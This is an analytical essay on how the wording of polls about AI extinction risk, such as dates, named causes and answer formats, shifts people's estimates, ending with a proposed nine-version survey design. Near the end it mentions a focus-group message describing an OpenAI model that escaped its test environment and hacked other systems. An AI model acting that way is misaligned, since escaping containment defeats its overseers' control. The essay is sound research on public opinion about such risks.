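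*Public opinion about existential risk* provides a much better comparison. It reports a survey that an intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, ran on the same website in July 2018. The 395 American participants typed in their estimates of the chance of human extinction within 50, 100 and 500 years, and saw the three periods in random order.

| Answer | 50 years | 100 years | 500 years |
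|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of extinction | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Average chance | 8% | 16% | 29% |
| Participants who gave 50% or more | 6% | 13% | 30% |
| Participants who gave exactly 0% | 34% | 20% | 7% |
| Median confidence in the answer (0 to 100) | 80 | 65 | 57 |

The estimates are higher for longer periods however we summarise them. Some participants read that humans would "go extinct" and others that they would "be wiped out", but the wording made no significant difference. The weakness is that everyone answered about all three periods and could keep their answers consistent with one another. The order was random, so about 130 people must have been asked about each period first. Comparing only those first answers would amount to a small split-sample experiment, but the published results don't report them separately.

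The participants were also more confident about 50 years than about 500. If a poll offers "not sure", a nearer date may therefore draw more answers of every kind, including "likely", simply because fewer people opt out. (Confidence doesn't mean that they had thought about it much. In the comments, 49 participants volunteered that they rarely or never think about human extinction.)

One survey about AI does contain a higher probability for a nearer date, though for a much less alarming outcome than extinction. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 825 American adults when AI systems might be able to feel and perceive. Some respondents gave a probability for fixed years, and their medians were 5% for the time of the survey, 30% by 2034 and 60% by 2100. Others named the year by which the probability would reach a fixed level, and their median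 year for 90% was 2075, a higher probability than the first group gave for 2100.

The likely cause is the answer format. Dreksler and colleagues point out that people who had to name a year could not answer "never". Even sceptics therefore had to give a year by which the chance would reach 90%. When the survey asked how likely it was that AI would never have such experiences, the public's average answer was 37%. That implies a 63% chance that AI will have them at some time, slightly above the average of 58% for 2100, as the ordering rule requires.

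### The experiment on AI researchers

A survey of AI researchers comes much closer to a proper test. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. One question was about the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It had three versions, and no respondent saw more than one.

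| Version | Researchers | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it, no date | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it, no date | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Adding a date did not raise the answers. The median stayed at 5% and the average was 1.8 points lower. The published spread of the answers suggests a margin of error of about 2.1 points on that gap, so the drop could be chance. If adding a date had made the answers much higher, these averages would probably have shown it.

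Researchers who answered consistently should have given about the same number for both versions. In the same survey, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Someone who expects such machines within a few decades and fears they will end humanity has little reason to expect the disaster only after 2123. The hundred-year limit therefore excludes very little of the danger most of them probably had in mind. A ten-year limit would have excluded far more and made the danger feel much closer, but no group of researchers was asked about one.

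Naming a cause did raise the answers. The version about control had a median twice as high as the version about AI advances, and its average was 3.2 points higher, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points. Its answers shouldn't be higher, because it describes a narrower outcome. If humans can't control AI and this ends humanity, then AI advances have ended humanity too. In the 2022 edition of the survey, with about 150 researchers per version, the control version again had the higher median (10% against 5%) and average (20.5% against 15.7%), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

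These answers may still be consistent. The question asks about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing extinction, and some researchers may have taken the inability for granted. They would then be estimating how likely extinction is *if* humans can't control AI, which can be higher than the overall probability. Someone who sees a 40% chance of losing control, and a 30% chance of extinction if that happens, should answer 30% if they take the loss of control for granted and 12% if they don't. The survey can't distinguish researchers who read the question this way from those who found the more specific story more convincing.

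### A broader outcome with a lower average

Nearly everyone in the survey also estimated the long-run impact on humanity of machines that outperform humans at every task, assuming such machines will exist. The researchers divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% and the average was 9%.

That average is well below the 14.4% to 19.4% for the extinction questions, even though "extremely bad" includes extinction and other terrible outcomes. Only 38% gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance, compared with 41% to 51% for the extinction questions. These were largely the same people, since each participant got this question and one of the three about extinction. The assumption that the machines will exist should, if anything, have raised the average, because anyone who doubted it had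 to set that doubt aside.

A few researchers could give such answers without contradicting themselves. Someone might expect AI to take all power from humans permanently and still look after them well, which would count as disempowerment but perhaps not as extremely bad. But this seems unlikely to explain a gap of 5 to 10 points. The answer format seems a better explanation, because dividing up 100% makes people consider the good outcomes, which are left out of a question about extinction alone.

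But the format can't be the full explanation either. In 2022 the average for "extremely bad" was 14%, only slightly below the 15.7% for extinction with no date. By 2023 the "extremely bad" average had fallen to 9%, while the extinction average had barely moved. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but where Grace and colleagues checked, researchers from the two original conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample.

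Forecasts of AI progress broke the ordering rule more severely. Some researchers estimated when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans, and others when machines could do every *occupation*. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too. But the combined forecasts reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and only in 2116 for occupations. The questions weren't perfectly matched. Researchers asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and those asked about occupations had first answered questions about particular jobs. Even with these differences, 69 years is a large gap between milestones that seem nearly identical.

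In their timing forecasts, 196 individual participants, about 7% of the total, also gave probabilities that fell as the date moved further away. Grace and colleagues treated these answers as errors and removed them. Seven of the 196 gave answers that added up to 100%, so they probably misread the question and divided the probability among the periods. Members of the public mostly have less practice with probabilities, so they could well make such mistakes more often.

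### Was the survey biased from the start?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take the survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions reflect the perspective of people who already fear AI. Some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything, which not every researcher accepts. He argues that almost any result from such questions could support alarming conclusions. He would prefer a careful analysis of each risk to a survey about how much people should worry.

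Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. Her reply justifies asking the question but doesn't address Dietterich's point that the wording may push people towards alarming answers.

Dietterich may well be right about the level of the answers. Only 15% of those invited took part, and if others declined for the same reason he did, the survey missed some of the most sceptical researchers. Grace and colleagues looked for such bias and found none large enough to change the results much. But the objection does little to weaken the comparison between versions, because researchers were assigned them at random and all three mentioned extinction. The assumption that Dietterich criticised was also part of the "extremely bad" question, which had the lowest average of the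 four.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained that the survey never specified how extinction would happen or when the AI would become capable of causing it. In the experiment, adding a limit of 100 years left the median unchanged, but adding human inability to control AI, which at least outlines a mechanism, doubled it. A more precise question might therefore have produced more alarming headlines, though van Erven presumably wanted far more detail than that.

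### Why a detail can make an outcome seem likelier

Adding a detail to an event can raise people's estimates of its probability. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment on 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that this would happen and the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

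An invasion followed by a suspension of relations can't be more probable than a suspension, since it is only one of the ways a suspension could happen. But it is easier to imagine, because the invasion gives a reason for the suspension. People asked only about the suspension had to think of a reason themselves, and many probably found none.

Tversky and Koehler turned this idea into a general account in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. A description has more "support" the more evidence it brings to mind, and people compare its support with that of the alternative:

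judged probability of A = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for the alternative)

People usually give an event a higher total probability when its description is broken into parts, because the parts remind them of things they had overlooked. Tversky and Koehler asked students to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to various causes. One group put natural causes at 58% on average. Another group estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%.

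The theory can also explain why "extremely bad" scored so low. Suppose extinction has a support of 2 in a researcher's mind and "no extinction" has a support of 10. The researcher will answer 2 ÷ 12, or about 17%. If the survey replaces "no extinction" with four named outcomes that remind the researcher of cured diseases and cheap energy, their combined support might be 20. The answer then becomes 2 ÷ 22, or about 9%. The numbers are invented, but in this example one person could give both answers without learning anything new.

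Adding a date is less likely than adding a cause to make an outcome seem more probable. "Within 10 years" narrows the outcome just as "because humans lose control" does, but it doesn't explain how extinction would happen. A nearer date could draw more agreement only if it reminded people of a danger they overlook when thinking about the whole future. That could happen if "within 10 years" makes them think of today's AI companies and "at some point" makes them think of nothing in particular.

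Hearing a full story seems to raise estimates. In March 2026, the physicist Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the undated researcher question to the audience at a Harvard event before and after Soares summarised the case that advanced AI threatens extinction and the two discussed it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the average among the 89 people who answered both times rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among those who had heard only a little about the subject, it rose by 12 points. The evidence is weak because there was no comparison group, and the audience may have been persuaded by good arguments rather than by a vivid story.

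### Why a near date might raise the answer

How a time period is worded can make a danger feel close. In *When a Day Means More than a Year* (2004), Chandran and Menon describe four studies in which people read about health hazards that occur either "every day" or "every year". People who read "every day" felt more at risk themselves and were more concerned. Chandran and Menon explain that a day makes the hazard seem nearer and more concrete.

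This may not carry over to extinction. "Every day" describes how often a hazard strikes, and a disease that strikes every day also strikes every year. Extinction can happen only once, so "within 10 years" is a deadline. A deadline could still make the danger feel concrete, but it also excludes extinction after that date.

Respondents may also take the date as a hint, because a pollster who asks whether AI will end humanity within ten years seems to have some reason to think it might. Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues (1985) showed that people pick up such hints. The researchers asked German adults how much television they watched a day, giving some a scale that started at "up to half an hour" and others one that started at "up to 2½ hours". Only 16% of those with the lower scale reported more than 2½ hours, compared with 38% of those with the higher one. Apparently, respondents assumed that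 the middle of the scale was normal.

If dates work the same way, "within 10 years" suggests that the danger is close and "within 1,000 years" that it is remote. The effect should be strongest in people who know little about the subject. It should be much weaker when respondents see several dates, because a pollster who asks about 10, 50 and 100 years gives no hint about which is right.

Concern may also be lower for later dates because people care less about later harm. In *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994) found that the median American respondent valued saving one life today as much as saving six lives in 25 years or about 45 in 100 years.

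This alone can't make "within 50 years" less worrying than "within 10 years", because the next 50 years include the next 10. Concern can fall only if people picture extinction at one typical moment, such as the middle of the period, instead of adding up the years. The two invented people below do that, and they value lives as Cropper, Aydede and Portney's median respondent did. Their concern is the probability of extinction multiplied by a weight, which is about 0.70 for extinction 5 years away and one sixth for extinction 25 years away.

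| Belief about the risk | Concern about the next 10 years | Concern about the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% in every decade | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 10% in the first decade, 1% in each later one | 7.0 | 2.3 |

People who expect a constant risk are still slightly more worried about the longer period. Someone who expects most of the danger soon is three times as concerned about the shorter period as about the longer one, despite giving the longer one a higher probability. A pollster might therefore find that a nearer date makes the same people more concerned about extinction but lowers the probability they give it.

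### When a longer period raises perceived risk

Flood research suggests the opposite. In *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication* (2006), Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher told participants about the risk of flooding over one year or over a longer period, such as 30 years. Those who read about the longer period saw more danger. This is unsurprising, because a flood with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 26% chance of happening at least once in 30 years (1 − 0.99³⁰).

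A question about AI extinction gives no such percentage. Respondents have to work out how much risk the extra years add, and many may not try. The flood result is therefore good evidence that people respond to a larger number, but weaker evidence that they respond to a longer period alone.

Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher also found that people saw more risk after looking at photographs of flooded houses, so their results are consistent with the idea that concrete dangers feel greater. A nearer date might make AI extinction feel more concrete, but it would also leave fewer years in which extinction could happen. Agreement could rise or fall depending on which effect was stronger.

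### What the AI polls can test

| Explanation | Likelihood questions | Concern questions |
|---|---|---|
| Details make an outcome seem likelier | Higher when the question names a cause, little change for a bare date | The same |
| Near periods feel concrete | May be higher for a near date | Higher for a near date |
| A date is a hint | Higher for a near date than for none, if people see only one date | The same |
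| Concern fades with distance | No reversal | Higher for a near date among people who expect the danger soon |
| Longer periods add risk | Higher for a longer period | Higher for a longer period |

The prediction about named causes has the most support. Researchers gave a higher probability when the question mentioned human inability to control AI, although some may have read the question as conditional. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, more Americans worried about each of five named causes, including pandemics (53%), climate change (52%) and AI (46%), than about the end of the human race in general (43%). This also fits the prediction, though question order may have contributed.

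Rethink Priorities' rise from 9% for ten years to 22% for fifty fits the idea that longer periods add risk, but it can't refute the idea that a near date hints that the danger is close, because respondents apparently saw both dates. The researcher experiment comes closer to testing for hints, since each researcher saw only one date or none. The hundred-year limit didn't raise the average there, but a hundred years hardly suggests that the danger is close, and AI researchers need such hints less than other respondents do.

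No AI poll discussed so far has asked how concerned people are about extinction within a stated period, so two of the explanations have not been tested in the most direct way. Quinnipiac University Poll's 73%, for example, measures concern with no date. Age differences offer a small clue. In YouGov's poll, 62% of adults under 30 were concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 29% of those aged 65 and over, and YouGov noted that this gap was wider than the age gap in how likely people thought extinction was. Older people may worry less about a danger they don't expect to live to see. If so, adding "within 10 years" should raise their concern more than younger people's and narrow the gap. Or older people may just worry less about AI, in which case the date should make little difference.

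Evan Hubinger's ten-year estimate would complicate such a test today. He gave it in support of Jacob Coxon's resignation post, which had more than 110 million views on X when Axios reported on it in September 2026. If a ten-year question now drew more agreement than a fifty-year question or one with no date, the cause could be the nearer date or the fame of Hubinger's forecast.

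## Does mentioning extinction change support for action?

People can want governments to act against a danger they don't expect to happen. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. It said that reducing this risk should be a global priority alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement mentions extinction but gives no date. Pollsters who use it ask what the world should do, so the answers don't measure how likely people think extinction is or how worried they are about it.

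Rethink Priorities showed the statement to 2,407 US adults on 2 and 3 June 2023. It asked each person both whether they agreed with the statement and whether they supported it, and varied the order of the two questions. An estimated 59% of adults agreed and 26% disagreed, while 58% supported the statement and 22% opposed it. Other researchers have since used the same statement, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* collects several of their results.

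| Who answered | When | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| US adults (Rethink Priorities) | June 2023 | 59% |
| 1,001 US voters (YouGov) | July 2023 | 70% |
| 273 Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | About 40% |
| 89 people at a Harvard talk on AI extinction | March 2026 | 93% before, 96% after |

The named outcome is the same in every row, so it can't explain the range. The audience at the talk had chosen to be there. The low figure for students fits Rethink Priorities' finding that adults aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree, although Rethink Priorities estimated that a majority of that group still supported the statement.

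### Backing the priority without expecting extinction

Many people who agree with the statement think extinction is unlikely. Before the Harvard talk, 43% of the audience put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment below 40%, choosing "unlikely", "possible but unlikely" or a lower answer. Since 93% agreed with the statement, at least 36% must have agreed with it and also put the chance below 40%.

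Supporting action against even a small chance of extinction is reasonable because the harm would be so large. If AI has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected loss is 80 million lives, more than in a disaster certain to kill 50 million. The essay title *Big bang, low bar* summarizes the principle that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously.

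The statement is also easy to agree with because agreeing doesn't require giving up another priority. A respondent can put AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war and still rank it below both. Jain found that just 6% of voters in 2026 included AI when they could name only two top issues. Rethink Priorities warned that people who agree with the statement may not support specific policies, and some who reject it may support them.

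People can also disagree with the statement without being certain that humanity is safe. In the June 2023 poll, twice as many adults disagreed with it as put the chance of extinction by 2100 at exactly zero.

### Why some people disagreed

Rethink Priorities asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the statement and why. Its paper *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the comments of the 342 who disagreed. One comment could contain several reasons.

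| Reason | Share of those who disagreed | One respondent's version, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | Climate change will make us extinct much sooner |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | Governments using AI on their own people are a bigger danger |
| AI is not yet a threat | 21.6% | Siri can't even take dictation reliably |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% | AI does only what people program it to do |
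| AI has benefits | 8.8% | We should embrace the technology |
| AI isn't capable of harm | 5.0% | AI can't be conscious |

(A short summary, Rethink Priorities' *AI surveys*, gives 7.9% for the view that AI is not yet a threat. In the full report, 7.9% is the share who gave that reason *and* said other priorities mattered more.)

About half of those who disagreed mentioned other priorities, the view that AI is not yet a threat, or both. Many of these comments were about timing, such as that climate change was closer or that war and pandemics were already happening. Others who mentioned other priorities were concerned with severity and thought it was extreme to compare AI with nuclear war. Someone who expects AI to do serious damage, but less than a nuclear war would, could reject the CAIS statement and accept one that left out the comparison.

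The statement has no date, so respondents had to supply their own. One didn't believe AI would threaten extinction within the next century, while another thought it might become a serious concern in a few years. A third had written a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that 39 years had passed. Adding "within 20 years" might answer people who think the danger is too distant to matter now, but it would give the first respondent a new reason to disagree.

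Rethink Priorities was struck by how many people seemed to think that if AI can't cause extinction today, nobody needs to worry about it today. That follows only if there will be enough time to prepare later. Some respondents may have assumed this without writing it down.

Younger people who disagreed were more likely than older ones to mention other priorities (43.3% compared with 27.8%), often climate change. Older people seem to have rejected the idea of extinction somewhat more often. These comparisons were exploratory, and the sample wasn't weighted to match the population. People also don't always know why they hold a view, so answering the objection they wrote down might not change their minds.

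### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Some critics want less talk of extinction because they think it draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* responds to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop discussing a future AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. The criticism rests partly on the testable claim that people who hear about extinction worry less about AI's present harms.

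*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments on this question, with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants were randomly assigned to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines each group read would differ in content but not tone.

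Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely various outcomes are in the next ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table compares people who read the existential headlines with people who read none. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect.

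| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
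| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The existential headlines made AI seem somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. A difference of 0.25 would result if one person in four moved up one point on the five-point scale. The only result that suggests distraction, a drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, disappeared in the larger third one. So the distraction claim looks wrong, at least for people's views right after reading a few headlines. The experiments didn't measure the effect of years of such coverage, or whether it leaves newspapers and politicians with less time for present harms. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that the public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

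Participants thought existential risks were less likely than immediate harms but rated the impact of the two about the same. That is surprising if they were picturing everyone dying. Perhaps many had a milder disaster in mind, or had rated job losses and misinformation so high that the scale had little room left for anything worse.

Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI policies and whether participants would sign a petition, but their article reports results only for the ratings. It therefore doesn't show whether reading about extinction makes people want more regulation.

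### Which harms make people want to act?

Two later studies asked about action more directly, and extinction came last in both. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four random messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk did worst on average and ranked last or second-last in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

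This method measures only how messages compare with one another. Respondents had to pick the most and least compelling message in each set, even if they would have signed a petition after reading any of the 18, or after reading none of them. Extinction could therefore rank last and still increase support for regulation, and jobs could rank first without making anyone act. The study had no control group that saw no message, and it asked people only to choose between messages. With only three messages per theme, one weak message can also lower a theme's ranking, as happened with mental health, where a line about AI as a therapist did badly.

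Trippenbach and colleagues go well beyond this in their recommendations. They want campaigners to start with jobs, children and relationships, then turn public anger into general rules such as safety tests before release and independent audits, which would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They admit that such a campaign might achieve only parental controls on chatbots. They attribute the weakness of extinction messages to people's reluctance to think about death, poor grasp of exponential growth and lack of personal experience of the danger. They draw these explanations from research on other subjects and acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for them in the case of AI.

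The other study is a British experiment by Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements. In its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the Lab planned to have random groups read about different AI harms and to measure real actions as well as intentions. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a forum post by a technology entrepreneur, describes the results from 3,467 adults. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

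The index was probably scaled to make its top result exactly 100, so the 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. Over a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure doesn't show which harm produced the most signatures. Because participants were assigned at random, the experiment is still better evidence than the American ranking. The middling score for jobs suggests that the best theme depends on the country or on the other themes tested. Trippenbach and colleagues tested jobs without including an environmental message.

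### The debate over what to stress

The forum post argues that campaigners should lead with nearby harms because an organised public sustains regulation. As evidence, it compares the roughly 300 people at the largest protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, with the more than 1,800 signatures on a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania. But signing a petition takes far less time than attending a protest, so much of that gap has nothing to do with extinction.

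The post also reports that worry about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, citing the Seismic Foundation. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which has two authors who work at the foundation, reports that concern about loss of control is steady at about 60%. The figures presumably come from different questions, and neither is good evidence that warnings about extinction backfire.

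People who favor mentioning extinction can point to the broad agreement with the CAIS statement and the attention it received, which even Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge. Their evidence that few people look up AI extinction comes from search data that ends in September 2025, a year before Jacob Coxon's widely read resignation post. Mentioning extinction may also persuade some audiences more than others. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* credits three people at the campaign group ControlAI with using it to persuade over a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly back safety measures.

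Some evidence suggests that information about catastrophic risk can persuade ordinary people too. In a pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, participants spent about three minutes on material about AI's catastrophic risks, and 80% then said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. But people are poor judges of how much their views have changed, and after reading such material they may feel that "more supportive" is the expected answer. Without a comparison group that read about something else, we can't tell how much of the 80% reflects a real change in opinion.

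Messages about extinction may persuade poorly because extinction is abstract, not because it is too extreme. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read stories about harm from AI. All the stories raised concern, but those about an identifiable victim raised it more than those that used statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. Extinction would have eight billion victims, with no one person to focus on, so a message that followed a single family might work better than the usual kind.

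Campaigners can also combine current problems with future catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August 2026 that reacted to messages about AI risk. The story that worked with both conservative and liberal men and women began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophe. The order may have helped, since each step makes the next easier to believe. But focus groups are small, and mentioning catastrophe may have added nothing to a story that was already persuasive.

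Nobody seems to have published a 2026 experiment comparing support for the same policy with and without extinction in the question. The closest results come from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters that used several framings for some questions. Support for government oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the framing. In simple agree-or-disagree questions, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems and 84% wanted Congress to make sure the risk of losing control of AI is addressed.

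Someone who thinks extinction is absurd can agree with both of those. When support is already that high, mentioning extinction can't raise it much further, but it could strengthen people's agreement. That happened at the Harvard talk, where agreement with the CAIS statement rose by only 3 points but the share who *strongly* agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

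## How can a survey measure the effect of the date and the outcome?

A pollster has to vary the date and the named outcome at random, and keep everything else the same, to separate their effects. One way is to combine three time horizons (10 years, 100 years and no date) with three outcomes (extinction, a catastrophe with a stated death toll, and "very bad outcomes"). Each respondent would answer only one of the nine resulting questions, chosen at random. The experiment on AI researchers worked similarly, but it had only three versions and no near date.

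### The nine questions

Every question would begin "How likely do you think it is that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause" and end in one of nine ways.

| Outcome | 10 years | 100 years | No date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | "human extinction within the next 10 years?" | "human extinction within the next 100 years?" | "human extinction?" |
| Catastrophe | "a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's people within the next 10 years?" | "a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's people within the next 100 years?" | "a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's people?" |
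| Very bad outcomes | "very bad outcomes for humanity within the next 10 years?" | "very bad outcomes for humanity within the next 100 years?" | "very bad outcomes for humanity?" |

The questions in the last column contain no time words at all, because "ever" or "eventually" could affect answers in its own way.

Each outcome in the table includes the one above it, so under the ordering rule the probabilities should never fall from left to right or from top to bottom. Extinction through falling births would be an exception, but few respondents are likely to think of it. If the ten-year question about extinction drew higher probabilities than the undated one, by more than chance could explain, the survey would show a reversal that no public poll has clearly shown.

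For the answers, GovAI's 2018 survey is a good starting point. It offered seven ranges, from "Very unlikely: less than 5% chance" to "Very likely: more than 95% chance", plus "I don't know". Two changes would help. The lowest range needs splitting, because about half of Public First's respondents answered below 1%. The verbal labels should also go, since people's cut-off for "likely" may change with the period. The options could be:

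- Less than 1%
- 1% to 4%
- 5% to 19%
- 20% to 49%
- 50% to 79%
- 80% or more
- Don't know

The choice of answer options would still affect how high the answers are, but it should affect comparisons between the nine groups much less, because they would all see the same list.

Pollsters should ask the question before mentioning anything else about AI, and they should keep people who answer "don't know" in the percentages. If more people are unsure about 100 years than about 10, leaving them out would make the groups differ in more than the wording they saw.

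The pollster should also choose the headline share and the main comparisons before seeing any answers. The headline could be the share who put the chance at 20% or more, and one main comparison could be extinction within 10 years against extinction with no date. Nine versions of the question make 36 possible pairs. Even if the wording had no effect, about two pairs would pass the usual 5% test by chance (36 × 0.05 = 1.8), and a newspaper could report either as a real effect.

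### How many people it would take

Suppose the true share is 30% for one version and 35% for another. The number of people needed to detect the difference depends on how often the pollster is willing to be wrong. By the usual convention, there should be at most a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists. The chance of finding a real one is called the power, and Wharton (2021), in the business school's guidelines on sample size, gives 80% as a frequent benchmark. The number of people per version is then:

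n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.65) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,370

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much the two shares vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the gap between them. Because the gap is squared, small gaps require much larger samples. Telling 30% from 40% takes about 350 people per version, compared with about 5,400 for telling 30% from 32.5%.

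With 1,370 people for each of nine versions, the experiment needs about 12,350 people in all. That is far more than most polls have, but it is feasible, since YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans its question about the end of the human race in a single day.

### A cheaper design and its catch

The pollster could save money by pooling the outcomes. Everyone asked a ten-year question would be in one group, whichever outcome it named, and everyone asked an undated question would be in another. Three groups of 1,370 would require about 4,100 people, or about 460 for each version of the question. YouGov (2026) surveyed 4,668 British adults about AI on one day in February, so a sample of this size is fairly easy to get.

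The catch is that pooling gives an average. Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026), in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, trace this definition back to the statistician Frank Yates in the 1930s. In the nine-version experiment it would be:

pooled effect of the date = (effect for extinction + effect for catastrophe + effect for very bad outcomes) ÷ 3

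Suppose leaving out the date raises agreement by 12 points for extinction, 3 for catastrophe and 0 for very bad outcomes. The average effect is 5 points, but anyone who applied that average to polls about extinction would underestimate the effect by more than half.

Pooling works well when the effects are similar. Walwyn and colleagues describe a trial of 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks, who received aspirin, streptokinase (a clot-dissolving drug), both or neither. Each drug's benefit appeared largely independent of the other's, so the researchers could use every patient to judge each drug.

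The effect of the date may depend on which outcome the question names. People who expect very bad outcomes from AI may mostly expect some of them soon, in which case a ten-year limit would hardly change their answers. But extinction within ten years is much harder to believe than extinction at some point, so the same limit could change answers about extinction much more. Economists have drawn unreliable conclusions by assuming that one treatment doesn't change the effect of another. Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025), in *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, examined 27 factorial experiments from leading journals. Nineteen had ignored this possibility, and more than half of their results lost statistical significance once the analysis allowed for it.

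The pollster could check whether the date matters more for one outcome than for another, but that takes even more people. The blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains why for experiments with two versions of each factor. The estimate of such a difference has twice the standard error of the estimate of the pooled effect, so matching its precision takes four times as many people. The difference is also likely to be only half as large as the pooled effect, which quadruples the required sample again.

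The nine-version experiment would do slightly worse, because its pooled effect averages three outcomes and so is more precise to begin with. The table shows the smallest differences, in percentage points, that samples of three sizes would detect with 80% power if the shares are around 30% to 35%.

| People in all | Date effect, outcomes pooled | Date effect for one outcome | Difference between two outcomes' date effects |
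|---|---|---|---|
| 4,100 | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| 12,350 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 20,810 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

A pollster who can afford to survey only 4,100 people could ask everyone about extinction and vary only the date, which is safer than pooling. Each date would then have about 1,370 respondents, enough to detect a 5-point effect on the answers that matter most. The pollster would learn nothing about the other outcomes but wouldn't need to make assumptions about them.

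### What weighting costs

All these numbers are for polls in which every respondent counts equally. In most polls, pollsters give more weight to people from groups that are underrepresented in the sample. This makes the sample more like the population, but it also increases random error because the result depends more on fewer people. The design effect is how many times larger a weighted sample must be to match the precision of an unweighted one.

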